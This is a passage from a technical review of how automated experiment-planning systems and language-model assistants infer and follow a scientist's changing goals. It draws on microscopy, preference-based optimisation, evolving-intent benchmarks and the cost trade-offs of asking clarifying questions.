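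When the operator says she is satisfied, the program fixes the target, stops asking for votes, and rescores all the stored spectra against the final target. As written, the algorithm rescores them only once, so until then the model is trained on scores that refer to different versions of the target. The operator cannot return to voting afterward, because the researchers did not want the program to keep prompting her.

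The researchers first tested the system on complete recordings of two films, with 2,500 locations each. An operator voted on ten spectra, favouring symmetrical curves, and the program then chose 200 more locations. With an ordinary Gaussian process, the mean squared error of the predicted similarity map was 0.059 for the first film and 0.066 for the second. With deep kernel learning, in which a neural network first condenses the image patches for the Gaussian process, the errors were 0.058 and 0.050. The improvement was larger on the second film, where the surface image gave less information about the spectra.

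In a live run on the second film, the system started with ten locations, chose 100 more and finished in under 30 minutes. Measuring all 16,384 points would have taken 15 to 24 hours. Biswas and colleagues concluded that the symmetry of the curves depends more on hidden defects than on the pattern visible at the surface. The operator looked for symmetrical curves throughout all these tests, and in the tests on recorded data she stopped voting after the first ten. The results show that votes can define a target, but the tests did not measure how well the system follows an operator who changes her mind halfway.

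### Comparisons, occasional feedback and corrected routes

People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to rate one. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses such choices to learn a person's utility function, which describes how much they value each possible outcome. The method alternates between asking for comparisons and running experiments.

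The program asks the scientist about the pair of outcomes whose better member has the highest expected value. Suppose outcome A is certainly worth 5 to her, B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and C is certainly worth 6. The expected value of the better option is 6 for A and C, 6.5 for A and B, and 7 for B and C. The program asks about B and C because her answer could reveal that B is worth more than C, the best outcome whose value is certain.

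In simulations, users answered 75 comparisons, either in one session after the first batch of experiments or spread over three sessions. The quality of the best design did not differ significantly between the two schedules. This result depends on the stationarity assumption, because the simulated utility functions never changed. If a real scientist's goal shifted after the first session, the program would choose the remaining experiments to suit her old preferences.

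The method uses one model to predict what each experiment will produce and another to estimate how much the person values the result. This separation would help after a goal shift because the program could keep the first model and replace only the second, though Lin and colleagues did not test this.

Waiting for answers also slows down an automated laboratory. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, let the experiments continue while an expert compares options whenever she has time. The program adds her estimated preference to the predicted result when it chooses the next experiment. In their simulations, the expert gave three comparisons at 10% of the steps on average. On standard test problems, this feedback consistently improved the search with a Gaussian process but made one search worse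 with a neural network. The simulated expert in these tests preferred options closer to the true optimum, so she knew far more than a real scientist would.

In other tests, the expert's preferences conflicted with the program's original objective, and feedback at 10% of the steps was enough to steer the search towards what she wanted. Rare feedback could therefore redirect an experiment after a goal shift. However, the model gives old comparisons as much weight as new ones. Suppose an expert preferred A to B in 30 comparisons, then changed her goal and preferred B in the next ten. The model's estimate of the chance that she prefers A would still be about 75%. With an average of 0.3 comparisons per step, the estimate would take about 100 steps after the shift to fall to 50%. Kristiadi and colleagues leave it to future work to let experts revise their answers after seeing results.

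A scientist can also correct the program's plan. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization* describes how robots can learn from a supervisor who replaces their planned routes. The planner scores each possible route on each objective, such as mapping moisture or testing a hypothesis, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. The scores are submodular, meaning that each extra robot adds less than the one before. When the supervisor suggests different routes, the program finds the smallest change to the weights that would have made the planner choose them.

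Suppose route A scores 0.8 for coverage and 0.2 for testing, and route B scores 0.4 and 0.7. If the weights are 0.8 for coverage and 0.2 for testing, A scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.46. When the geologist chooses B instead, the smallest change to the weights that fits her choice makes them about 0.59 and 0.47, where the two routes tie. The program still gives coverage more weight than testing, although she may have stopped caring about coverage. Small changes suit a gradual shift in balance, like the one in the LASSIE trial, but after a complete change of goal she may have to correct the robots several times.

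In a simulation with two hypotheses, two corrections brought the robots' routes close to those the supervisor's true weights would have produced. Sometimes no weights can reproduce a suggested route exactly, so the program uses weights that produce a close match. The mismatch could be evidence that the supervisor wants something that is not on the list of objectives.

The methods differ in what they allow to change:

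| Method | What the scientist provides | What the method treats as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| TESA | Marks on interesting points | The true set of interesting points |
| Dynamic recommender | Votes on spectra | Nothing during voting, then the target |
| Preference exploration | Choices between pairs of outcomes | Her utility function |
| Intermittent feedback | Occasional choices between pairs of options | Her underlying preferences |
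| Inverse submodular maximisation | Corrected routes | The list of objectives, but not their weights |

### Automated microscopy in 2026

Some newer microscopy systems use several rewards at once, so they depend less on choosing the right one at the start. *PATHFINDER* (Barakati, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for locations that look unusual in the initial image with a reward for a strong measured response. The program looks for measurements that extend the *Pareto front*, the set of locations that no other location beats on both rewards, instead of adding the two rewards together.

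In a live experiment on a ferroelectric film, the program took 10 random measurements and then chose 50 more by itself. One version judged how unusual a location was by comparing it with the whole image, and another compared it only with the locations already measured. The second version covered a wider range of structures, because each measurement made the program less likely to choose similar places.

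Barakati and colleagues note that an operator may change her mind about which objects are interesting as data arrive or after colleagues advise her. Their design lets her update the rewards and the balance between exploration and exploitation during a run. The live experiment did not test this, because the program chose all 50 measurements without her.

Changing the reward may not be enough, because different goals can also favour different models and sampling rules. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (Kalinin, 2026) simulated experiments using stored electron microscope data. One goal was to find the strongest response, and the program earned a reward whenever a measurement exceeded all earlier ones. The other was to learn how structure predicts response across the specimen, and the reward was the fall in the model's uncertainty, given less weight while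 the model had little data.

With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, each reward worked best for its own goal. With deep kernel learning, however, reducing uncertainty was especially effective at finding the strongest response. Kalinin also trained a separate controller for each goal to decide when to take images and when to take spectra. Simple rules, which need no retraining after a goal shift, sometimes found stronger responses than these controllers.

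The uncertainty reward was a poor measure of progress. For the random forest and deep kernel learning, a fall in uncertainty had little connection with immediately better predictions. For a convolutional neural network, the connection was negative, so uncertainty could fall while predictions got worse. A scientist who switched to this goal and watched only the reward could easily think the experiment was going well. Kalinin kept the goal fixed within each simulated experiment, so the results do not show what a scientist loses by switching goals.

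Laboratories are also starting to use AI agents to run microscopes. According to *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), good results on one set of microscopy tasks do not necessarily carry over to unseen ones. If the scientist's goal changes halfway through a session, the agent may well face an unseen task.

### Data gathered under the old goal

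A strength reading stays valid when the geologist moves on to a different question. If she now wants a map of the dune, she can use all 20 readings from the earlier example, even though the robot placed them unevenly. As long as the robot chose each location using only readings already in the model, its choices add no information about the sand and cancel out of Bayes' rule. This requires a reasonable model and a complete record. If she had also steered the robot towards sand that looked loose without recording why, the model could underestimate the strength of the sand between the readings.

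She also has to keep the original measurements, because a score calculated for the old goal may be useless for the new one. Biswas and colleagues could rescore their spectra because they had stored them in full. Kalinin's reward used the total intensity in one energy band, and a scientist who had kept only that number could not calculate the total for a different band.

Reweighting is appropriate when the geologist wants an average for the whole site but sampled some parts too heavily while pursuing her old goal. Suppose 80% of the slope is dry, with a strength of 10, and 20% is wet, with a strength of 8. The true average is 9.6. If she has ten dry readings and 20 wet ones, their plain average is about 8.7. Weighting the two groups by area corrects this, but the estimate is less precise than one from 30 readings spread in proportion to area. If the standard deviation within each group is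 1, it is about as precise as an estimate from 15 such readings.

If a program chose the locations at random with varying probabilities, she can instead weight each reading by one divided by the probability of choosing its location. She can do this only if the program recorded those probabilities. Kalinin recommends storing the scores of the candidate locations and the chosen action with every observation, which would help. Weighting cannot correct for areas the program had no chance of visiting.

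The program should treat old preferences differently from old measurements, because preferences are evidence about the scientist's goal, which has changed. If her new goal is unrelated to the old one, the program should ignore her old votes and comparisons. If the goals overlap, it can give the old answers less weight. In the example with 30 old comparisons and ten new ones, counting each old comparison as a quarter of a new one lowers the estimated chance that she prefers A from 75% to 43%.

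The geologist should test a new hypothesis without the measurements that led her to it. Suppose the sand is equally strong at 20 locations, and she has four readings from each, so each average has a standard error of 0.5. The lowest of the 20 averages will typically be about 0.93 below the true strength by chance. If she takes four more readings at that location and pools all eight, the average will still be about 0.47 too low. The four new readings alone would have no such bias. A model of all 20 locations that allows for chance differences between them could also correct the error, but a simple test of the pooled readings would not.

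Mandel and colleagues likewise recommend confirming discoveries with a conventional follow-up experiment, usually on only some of the original points. They recommend this partly because a program like TESA samples different points at different times, so a change in conditions can look like a difference between places. If the dune dried out during the day, for example, morning and afternoon readings would differ even at the same spot. In a follow-up, the geologist could alternate between the wet sand and the peak, using the old readings only to decide where to sample and how many readings to take.

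## How well language-model assistants follow a changing goal

The systems that choose experiments need a scientist to express her goal in a particular form, such as marks on a graph, votes or corrected routes. With a language-model assistant, she can describe her goal in ordinary language, even if the designers didn't list it in advance. When her goal changes, the assistant still has to work out which of her earlier statements apply.

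Suppose the geologist asks an assistant to plan a survey of the dune. She tells it to sample every five metres, take three readings at each stop and finish before the afternoon wind. An hour later she writes that she wants to find out whether the wet sand weakens. She still needs to finish before the wind. She never cancelled the five-metre spacing, though it only made sense for the survey. Whether three readings are enough now depends on how small a dip she wants to detect.

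### Where an assistant keeps the goal

The simplest place to keep a user's goal is the conversation itself. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so nothing is lost, but the old instructions remain alongside the new ones, and the model has to determine each time which ones still apply.

Many assistants also write a plan, a summary or a memory file, which is shorter and which the user can read. It becomes outdated if the assistant doesn't rewrite it after the goal shifts. A summary written for the survey may also have left out a detail needed only for the test, such as which readings came after rain.

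An assistant can instead list candidate goals in ordinary language and estimate how likely each one is, much as the Bayesian filters described earlier do. It can then keep both "map the slope" and "test the dip" as possibilities for a while. The list becomes outdated if the assistant doesn't remove abandoned goals, and it is useless if the assistant never adds the new goal.

### Turning a fixed question into a changing one

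To test whether an assistant has followed a change in the user's goal, researchers need to know the right answer at the end. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, start with existing test questions, whose answers are known. They treat each question as the user's final goal and use a language model to generate goals the user might have had earlier.

They divide a goal into a task and its details. In one question, the task is to name an ancient village. The details are that it belongs to a National Historic Landmark dating back to A.D. 1350, that the landmark has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet, and that it lies 34 to 36 miles from Santa Fe's airport. A scripted conversation can change in three ways:

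- In a *reveal*, the user adds a detail she had left out, such as the length of the trail.
- In a *revision*, she first gives the date as 1400 and later corrects it to 1350.
- In a *switch*, she first asks something related, such as which landmarks near Santa Fe protect ancestral Pueblo sites, and then moves on to the village.

Only the switch is clearly a goal shift. A reveal doesn't change the goal, and in a revision the user may be either changing their mind or correcting a mistake. By the last message, the user has given every detail of the original question, so the reply can be graded against the original answer key.

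In the main test, each conversation contained two changes of each kind. Nine models worked on 200 grade-school maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 search questions and 50 software repairs. The newest were GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model saw the whole question at once, then when the goal changed along the way:

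| Model | Maths | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The maths results are the most informative. All nine models lost 16 to 22 percentage points on problems they otherwise almost always got right. The other samples are small, and Gemini's drop in software comes from a single task.

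Three models scored zero on software repairs with changing goals. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching files. The researchers had raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, so the zeros probably reflect the limit more than an inability to follow the user.

Newer models improved on some tasks but not others. GPT 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5 scored 82.0%, 83.0% and 80.5% in maths with changing goals, while their software scores rose from 0% to 62% to 80%. Predicting today's models' performance from these scores would be risky.

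### Losing track of the goal or failing to act on it

Separate tests with one kind of change at a time show which changes GPT 5.5 found hardest:

| Changes in the conversation | Maths | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

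Tack and colleagues conclude that switches are consistently the hardest. That holds for maths and databases but not for search, where switches lowered GPT 5.5's score by only three points and reveals lowered it by 19. Perhaps the model committed to an answer before it had enough information. Search is the closest of the four to how a researcher starts on a new topic, so an assistant that handled goal shifts perfectly might still fail her by starting too early.

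A model can fail after a switch because it misidentifies the user's new goal, or because it identifies the goal correctly and still gets the task wrong. To check the first possibility, the researchers had GPT 5.1 state the user's current goal after each message in the maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches.

To check the second, they restated the correct goal and all its current details in every message after the first. This raised GPT 5.5's database score after two switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when nothing changed. Restating the goal recovered about two-thirds of the loss, though this share is approximate because the test had 100 questions. The remaining loss suggests that outdated material in the conversation still distracts the model even when it has been given the right goal.

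Models also did worse when more details arrived after a switch than when they had to answer immediately after it. They could often pick up the new task but had trouble combining what still applied from before the switch with what came after. Extra reasoning before each reply did not consistently help GPT 5.1.

Long conversations might cause errors even if the goal never changed. GPT 5.1 got 87.0% of the maths problems right in conversations of four messages with three changes. When the researchers added three messages that only repeated earlier ones, it scored 87.5%. When they added three more changes instead, it scored 82.0%. They conclude that the changes caused the drop. This is plausible, but the two longer versions differ by only 11 problems out of 200, and the repeated messages may have served as reminders.

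The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on maths conversations with changing goals, rewarding it only when its final answer was correct. After fewer than 50 training steps, its score on such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, while its score on ordinary questions stayed about the same (94% before, 95% after). They did not report whether the gain carried over to other kinds of task. The model may partly have learned patterns in the scripted conversations, where phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that" mark the changes.

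### Shifts that nobody announces

A scripted user who announces every change of goal is easier to follow than an expert who changes goals without saying so. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a set of tests in which the simulated user can make such unannounced changes.

The tasks come from an online shop and from customer service for a retailer and an airline. Each task has a network of related goals. A user who wants black wide-leg jeans in a certain size for under $20 might add a requirement (faux fur), drop one (the size), replace one (grey instead of black) or move to a different purchase. The user's opening request also has a controlled flaw. For example, she may ask for something that fits her budget without giving the $20 limit, which raises the number of matching products from 14 to 25.

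The user has limited patience, set at 10 points in the main comparison. Each question uses 2 points and each rejected proposal uses 4, while searching the shop uses none. The assistant can therefore ask five questions, or make one wrong proposal and ask three. When too few points remain for another question, it has to submit its best answer.

Once her patience reaches a set level, some changes to her goal become possible, each with a 60% chance of happening. The assistant may also prompt her to reconsider her goal by asking about something she could change. She first answers according to her old goal and may then abandon it, so her truthful answer can be out of date by the assistant's next move.

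How much the assistant's question matters depends on the simulated user's personality. The "rational" user in the main comparison can change her goal only at the first question or proposal. A relevant question has a 20% chance of prompting a shift, and if it doesn't, the scheduled 60% chance applies. Asking a relevant question instead of an irrelevant one therefore raises the chance of a shift only from 60% to 68% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). For the "dependent" user, a relevant first question prompts a shift 80% of the time, and the schedule can't cause one that early.

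Zhang and colleagues report four groups of measures, which they call GRIP:

- *Grounding* is the score on the task, and how much of it the assistant earned after learning all the user's hidden requirements.
- *Role-realism* is whether judges can recognise a simulated user's personality from her messages.
- *Inquiry* is whether questions address missing information, whether the assistant recovers all of it, and how much patience is left.
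- *Persistence* is how well and how quickly the assistant recovers after a shift, and how many of its failures would have been correct under the old goal.

They tested ways of asking questions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are the average task scores out of 100 with shifts switched on:

| Assistant | Shop | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Asks free-form questions | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
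| Keeps a revisable memory | 56.3 | 69.2 | 57.7 |
| Also checks its answers and learns from earlier tasks | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |

The revisable memory separates requirements into those that currently hold, those still unknown, and those that later evidence has overturned. This is a sensible way to deal with stale plans, but it improved results by only about two points over free-form questioning. Asking any questions at all made a much larger difference in customer service.

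In retail service, the most elaborate assistant scored 71.4 with goal shifts and 86.4 without them, while the one that asked nothing scored 49.9 and 73.4. When the most elaborate assistant failed after a shift that changed the right answer, 74% of its final submissions would have been correct under the previous goal. In the shop, the figure was 8%, so most failures there had other causes.

Nearly half of this assistant's retail score on tasks with hidden requirements came from cases where it had not learned everything the user wanted, compared with about 15% when the goal did not shift. A correct guess is fine when a shopper can see that the item is right, but it is less reassuring in research, where the scientist may have no quick way to check.

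The researchers also tested four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-max. With the most elaborate method, GPT-5.5 had the best scores of the five models in retail (79.6) and airline service (70.0). In the shop it scored 48.0, lower than when it asked free-form questions. More of its questions addressed missing information, but it less often recovered everything it needed.

The choice of simulated user mattered even more. On the same retail tasks, the most elaborate assistant scored 78.3 with the dependent user and 42.8 with an "avoidant" one, who often declines to answer. Zhang and colleagues chose these personalities as stress tests and do not claim to know how common they are. A single score for "following the user" therefore depends heavily on which user the designers simulate.

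### Ranking candidate goals during a conversation

The basic assistance game described earlier assumes that a person has one fixed reward function. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace this function with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. They call the result an *Open-Universe Assistance Game*. The assistant's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies. For example, someone might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then rule out dairy.

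Nobody can calculate the best strategy for such a game exactly, because the possible goals include anything a person can put into words. Their practical method, GOOD (short for "GOals from Open-ended Dialogue"), uses language models to approximate it:

1. After each exchange, a model proposes new sets of goals or edits existing ones. It may include goals that the user has only implied.
2. It removes sets that have become unlikely or that the assistant has already achieved.
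3. It ranks the rest, and the assistant acts on the likely ones or asks about the doubtful ones.

In one version, the ranking works like a tournament. A model sees two sets of goals and the conversation, and decides which set is more likely. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points, with smaller amounts for ties. Each set's score is

(wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

With the standard settings, the assistant acts on a set only if its score is at least 0.85 and the scores are not too uncertain. A set that has won all three of its comparisons scores 0.875 and passes. Losing a fourth comparison would lower its score to 0.70, and it would then need eight wins in total to pass.

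These scores measure how well a goal does against the others on the list, not the probability that it is correct, so if every candidate is wrong, one of them may still win. If an implementation carried points over between exchanges, old results could also make the list slow to change. For example, a goal with 20 wins from the survey would have to lose four times before its score fell below 0.85.

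In a test on 30 multiple-choice questions, the tournament found the correct answer every time when it was among 20 candidates, while models asked directly to pick the likeliest candidate were right about 60% of the time. When the system had to write its own candidates, which might not include the correct answer, the tournament was right 33% of the time, about as often as models that answered without a list. Ranking is therefore easier than getting the right candidate onto the list, which is the difficulty when a researcher has an original question.

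Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on shopping, household robotics and programming. The newest models they used were small versions of GPT-5.4. In every area, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the full conversation or a summary, at a somewhat higher cost per exchange. This comparison favors GOOD because they tried seven configurations of it and only one of each alternative.

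GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but the researchers expected this because the scoring penalised assistants that displayed no goals. A visible list of goals still helps a user who wants to correct it.

The researchers designed GOOD for preferences that evolve, but their experiments provide little evidence about goal shifts because they mostly tested it on hidden preferences. A language model played each user from a fixed profile, such as a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake. The assistant had to discover what the user wanted, and the user's wishes stayed the same throughout.

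### Research that continues while the user is away

An agent doing "deep research" may search and write for a long time after a single message. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the dune experiments, studied this in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* They tested how one fact about the user, given at the start, shows up in the agent's searches, drafts and final report, but they did not test changing goals.

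Agents received pairs of requests that differed only in one fact about the user. In one pair, a student in Suzhou wants to go backpacking in Southeast Asia, and only the last sentence differs: "I am male" or "I am female". Language models then judged which version of the request each agent's searches and recommendations suited, without being shown which one the agent had received. The main study covered 24 tasks and five families of models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

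A pair scored 1 if both outputs leaned towards their own user and 0 if there was no difference. The average was 0.83 for final reports but only 0.15 for searches. Liu and colleagues caution that the two scores do not measure strength on the same scale. In a smaller exploratory study, agents working for the two users covered the same broad sub-question in 363 of 390 comparisons, though they divided their searches differently.

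When two facts about the user varied, 25 of the 29 final reports that the judges could classify reflected both, although none of 266 searches did.

The measurements are coarse. The averages cover only the 63% of main pairs in which the judges could classify both final reports. The paper's human evaluation lists 312 items per round, but its agreement figures were scaled up from the proportions in a preserved audit of 13 items.

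Still, the results suggest two difficulties for someone whose goal shifts while an agent is working. She could learn little from the agent's searches about whether it had understood her, because they would look much the same for a different user. She could learn more from a draft, but in 84 of 86 runs with both searches and a saved draft, the agent saved its first draft after its last search. If she realised from the draft that she now wanted something else, the agent would already have finished collecting evidence for the old request. Nobody in this study changed the question to see how much of that evidence would still be useful.

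### From simulated users to experts

Models that can solve a maths problem nearly every time fail on it much more often after a few announced changes, and this finding probably applies to expert users too. A research project has a longer history, vaguer requests and more material from abandoned lines of work, so there is little reason to expect outdated instructions to cause less trouble there. The size of the effect in research is uncertain, because the tests differ from research in ways that could raise or lower the scores.

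The simulated users change goals regardless of what they find. Tack and colleagues write the whole sequence in advance, and scheduled shifts in Drift-Bench++ are random draws from the available goals. The geologist, by contrast, turned back because of a dip in the readings, and an assistant that had seen the same readings could have guessed that she might want to check them. Neither test includes that kind of clue, so in this respect the scores may understate how well an assistant could follow an expert.

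In other respects, tests with simulated users probably overstate how well assistants follow a changing goal. The software that simulates a user can look up a complete goal for every message. An expert whose question is still forming has no complete goal to consult, so an assistant may ask her about a requirement that doesn't exist yet. Simulated users also reject a wrong proposal at once, whereas a geologist who receives a sampling plan that suits her old goal might carry it out for a day before noticing.

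Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 conversations between real users and a working AI agent service, and found examples of all four kinds of goal change in their network. Among the conversations on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. The findings show that such problems occur outside simulations, but the 23.7% is not a rate of goal shifts, and the data do not separate scientists from other users. As discussed earlier, records of scientists' own chats rarely show what their goal was at each point.

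These tests include almost no shifts from exploring to confirming. The closest case is what Tack and colleagues call a "survey-then-focus" switch, as when a user asks about landmarks near Santa Fe and then about one village. The search narrows, but the user has no hypothesis to test, and the village has one correct name however she came to ask about it.

When the geologist starts to test the dip, she also needs the assistant to keep the readings that suggested it out of the test. The evolving-goal tests score a model on whether it carries over every detail that still applies and drops the rest. They would not penalize an assistant that did this perfectly but pooled the old readings with the new ones.

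## When to ask the expert, and how to show the inferred goal

An assistant that suspects a goal shift can carry on with the old goal, switch to the new one, or ask. Each question interrupts the expert's work, and she will soon ignore an assistant that asks whenever she does something odd, even though asking seems safest. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely the shift is and how harmful each mistake would be.

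### Carry on, switch or ask

Suppose we count costs in minutes of the geologist's time. If she has started testing the dip and the assistant carries on with the survey, she loses 10 minutes. If she is still surveying and the assistant switches to testing, she loses 4. A question takes 1 minute, and for now we assume that her answer is always right. Let b be the assistant's belief that her goal has shifted, which could come from a filter like the one described earlier. The expected costs are:

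- Carry on: 10b
- Switch: 4(1 − b)
- Ask: 1

Asking is better than carrying on when b is above 0.10, and better than switching when b is below 0.75. If the assistant can't ask, it should switch once b passes 4/14, or about 0.29. A question helps most at that point, because carrying on and switching would each lose an average of 2.9 minutes.

In the earlier example, the filter's belief rose to 0.43 after one return to the wet sand, 0.74 after two and 0.89 after three. With these costs, the assistant should ask after the first return. If it still hasn't asked by the third, it should switch without asking. But that filter included only one explanation for a return. With the four equally likely explanations considered earlier, b is about 0.22, and asking is best again.

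The range narrows when interruptions are more disruptive or answers are less reliable. If her answer is right 90% of the time and the assistant follows it, the assistant still errs 10% of the time, so the expected loss from asking becomes 1 + 0.1 × 10b + 0.1 × 4(1 − b), or 1.4 + 0.6b.

| Cost of a question | How often the answer is right | Ask when b is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 0.10 and 0.75 |
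| 2 | Always | 0.20 and 0.50 |
| 3 | Always | Never |
| 1 | 90% | 0.15 and 0.57 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 and 0.42 |
| 1 | 60% | Never |

When mistakes are more serious, asking is worthwhile over a wider range of b. If the next step would occupy the robot for hours, making both mistakes ten times as bad, a reliable one-minute question is worth asking whenever b is between 0.01 and 0.975.

The thresholds are reliable only if the assistant's belief is accurate. An assistant that puts b at 0.80 when the true chance is 0.50 will switch without asking and lose an average of 2 minutes instead of 1. The calculation also leaves out a fourth option, waiting for her next action, which makes sense if that action will probably make her goal clear and little can go wrong in the meantime.

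### Which doubt to ask about

An assistant usually has several doubts and can't ask about all of them. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InterQuest*, describe a search assistant for products, restaurants and tours that picks the doubt with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the assistant's confidence that its inference about the user is valid for the current search. Entropy is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when the assistant is certain either way.

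This rule ignores how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose the assistant has two doubts, with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.3, and the times in the example above apply to both. The rule would have it ask about the first, which has the higher entropy (1 bit against 0.88). But asking about the second would save more time, 1.8 minutes on average against 1, because at 0.5 the assistant can already limit the expected loss by switching, which wastes little time if it is wrong.

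Even so, choosing questions this way made the assistant's inferences about its users more accurate. Eighteen people searched with three versions of the system, then judged whether the statements it had inferred about them were true. On average, they judged 87.5% of the statements true when the system used entropy-based questions, compared with 57.6% when it used the same user model but chose questions by a fixed rule. Participants had already confirmed or corrected some of these statements when they answered the questions, which probably helped. The statements also described lasting preferences, such as caring about hygiene in every restaurant, so the study did not test whether the assistant could follow a goal shift.

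Most of the errors with the fixed rule (46 of 61) concerned how widely a preference applied. Someone who cared about the capacity of a thermos flask, for example, might not care about the capacity of other household goods. An assistant faces a similar problem after a goal shift, when some of the geologist's old instructions still apply and others don't. Asking which ones still apply could therefore be more useful than asking about the new goal, which the assistant may already have guessed.

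### When the expert cannot answer

The assumption that the expert's answer is always right fails if she doesn't yet have a goal to report. De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021), in *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, give the example that few people planning a day out in a foreign city could say in advance how many museums they are willing to visit, because it depends on what else is available and whether they can shop in between.

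Mei and colleagues found similar difficulties in a preliminary study in which nine people described what they wanted to know about a series of products, restaurants or tours. Six had trouble recalling everything that mattered to them, five had trouble putting it into words, and four started with only a vague idea.

*Navigating the Unknown* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction as Ram and colleagues between hidden needs, which people don't mention, and latent needs, which they recognise only when prompted. One participant, who was planning to learn baseball, had never thought about what style of coach he wanted until the assistant asked.

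An expert asked about a need she hasn't yet put into words may form an answer on the spot and change it an hour later. If the geologist has just seen one odd reading and the assistant asks which hypothesis she is testing, she may name the most obvious one even though she is still exploring. The assistant should therefore accept "I don't know yet" as an answer and continue to treat both testing and exploring as possible goals. Asking may also push her to settle on a goal too early, which is one way an assistant can influence what an expert pursues.

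### Five ways to check

A check doesn't have to be a direct question about the goal. These are five forms it could take on the dune:

| Form | Example | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What are you trying to find out now?" | The goal may be one the assistant hasn't thought of | Takes the most effort to answer |
| Choice between two readings | "Are you testing the dip, or checking the instrument?" | Two explanations are much likelier than the rest | Both may be wrong |
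| Editable goal statement | "Goal: test whether wet sand weakens. Finish before the wind." | Goals change gradually, or old instructions linger | She may stop reading it |
| Two contrasting next steps | "Next: unsampled dry sand, or wet sand on another dune?" | She can't yet name her goal | She may choose for an unrelated reason |
| Pause before costly work | "This will take three hours. Is the dip still the question?" | A mistake would be expensive | Someone has to be there to answer |

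People seem to prefer questions that are easy to answer but don't confine them to the listed options. In interviews after the preliminary study by Mei and colleagues, 13 of 18 participants said closed questions generally worked better, although they liked having the option to add details. The finished system offered multiple-choice answers with space for comments, and users added something 32% of the time. In the main study, 16 of 18 people found the number of questions acceptable. Asked when they might refuse to answer, 14 mentioned questions that were complex or slow to answer, and 13 mentioned those with an unclear purpose. An assistant should therefore say why it is asking and let people skip the question.

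Offering the geologist a choice of next steps helps the assistant infer her goal only if the two goals favour different steps. If a location serves both the survey and the test, she may choose it under either goal. Her reason for choosing a step also matters, as the explanations in the LASSIE system showed on Mount Hood, so the assistant could label each step with the goal it serves and let her correct the label.

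### Suggestions in place of questions

De Peuter and colleagues argue that assistants should infer designers' goals while helping them, without disrupting their work more than necessary. Most design tools require a designer to specify the goal first and then search for a solution. But designers often discover what they want by trying things out, and identifying a nontrivial goal can take hundreds of questions. Methods that rely on these questions also tend to assume that the goal doesn't change (the stationarity assumption).

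The researchers instead propose an assistant that suggests one change to the current design, shows the result, and learns from what the designer does next. In the day-trip example, it might suggest adding the Eiffel Tower and show the new route with its extra length and cost. The designer can accept the suggestion or make a different change, so she stays in control and can correct a wrong guess immediately.

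To learn from the expert's reaction, the assistant needs a model of how she makes decisions. In the researchers' model, she first picks a change of her own, then decides whether the assistant's suggestion is better, and finally drops the chosen change if it would be worse than doing nothing. She is noisily rational at each stage and looks only a few steps ahead. If the model left out that limit, the assistant could mistake her failure to plan ahead for a preference.

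By the earlier calculation, a suggestion can be less reliable than a question and still be about as useful, because it takes so little of the expert's time. Suppose she looks at a suggestion for 0.2 minutes and her reaction reveals her goal correctly 90% of the time. Suggesting is then better than silently carrying on or switching when b is between 0.06 and 0.74, which is almost the same range as for a one-minute question that she always answers correctly.

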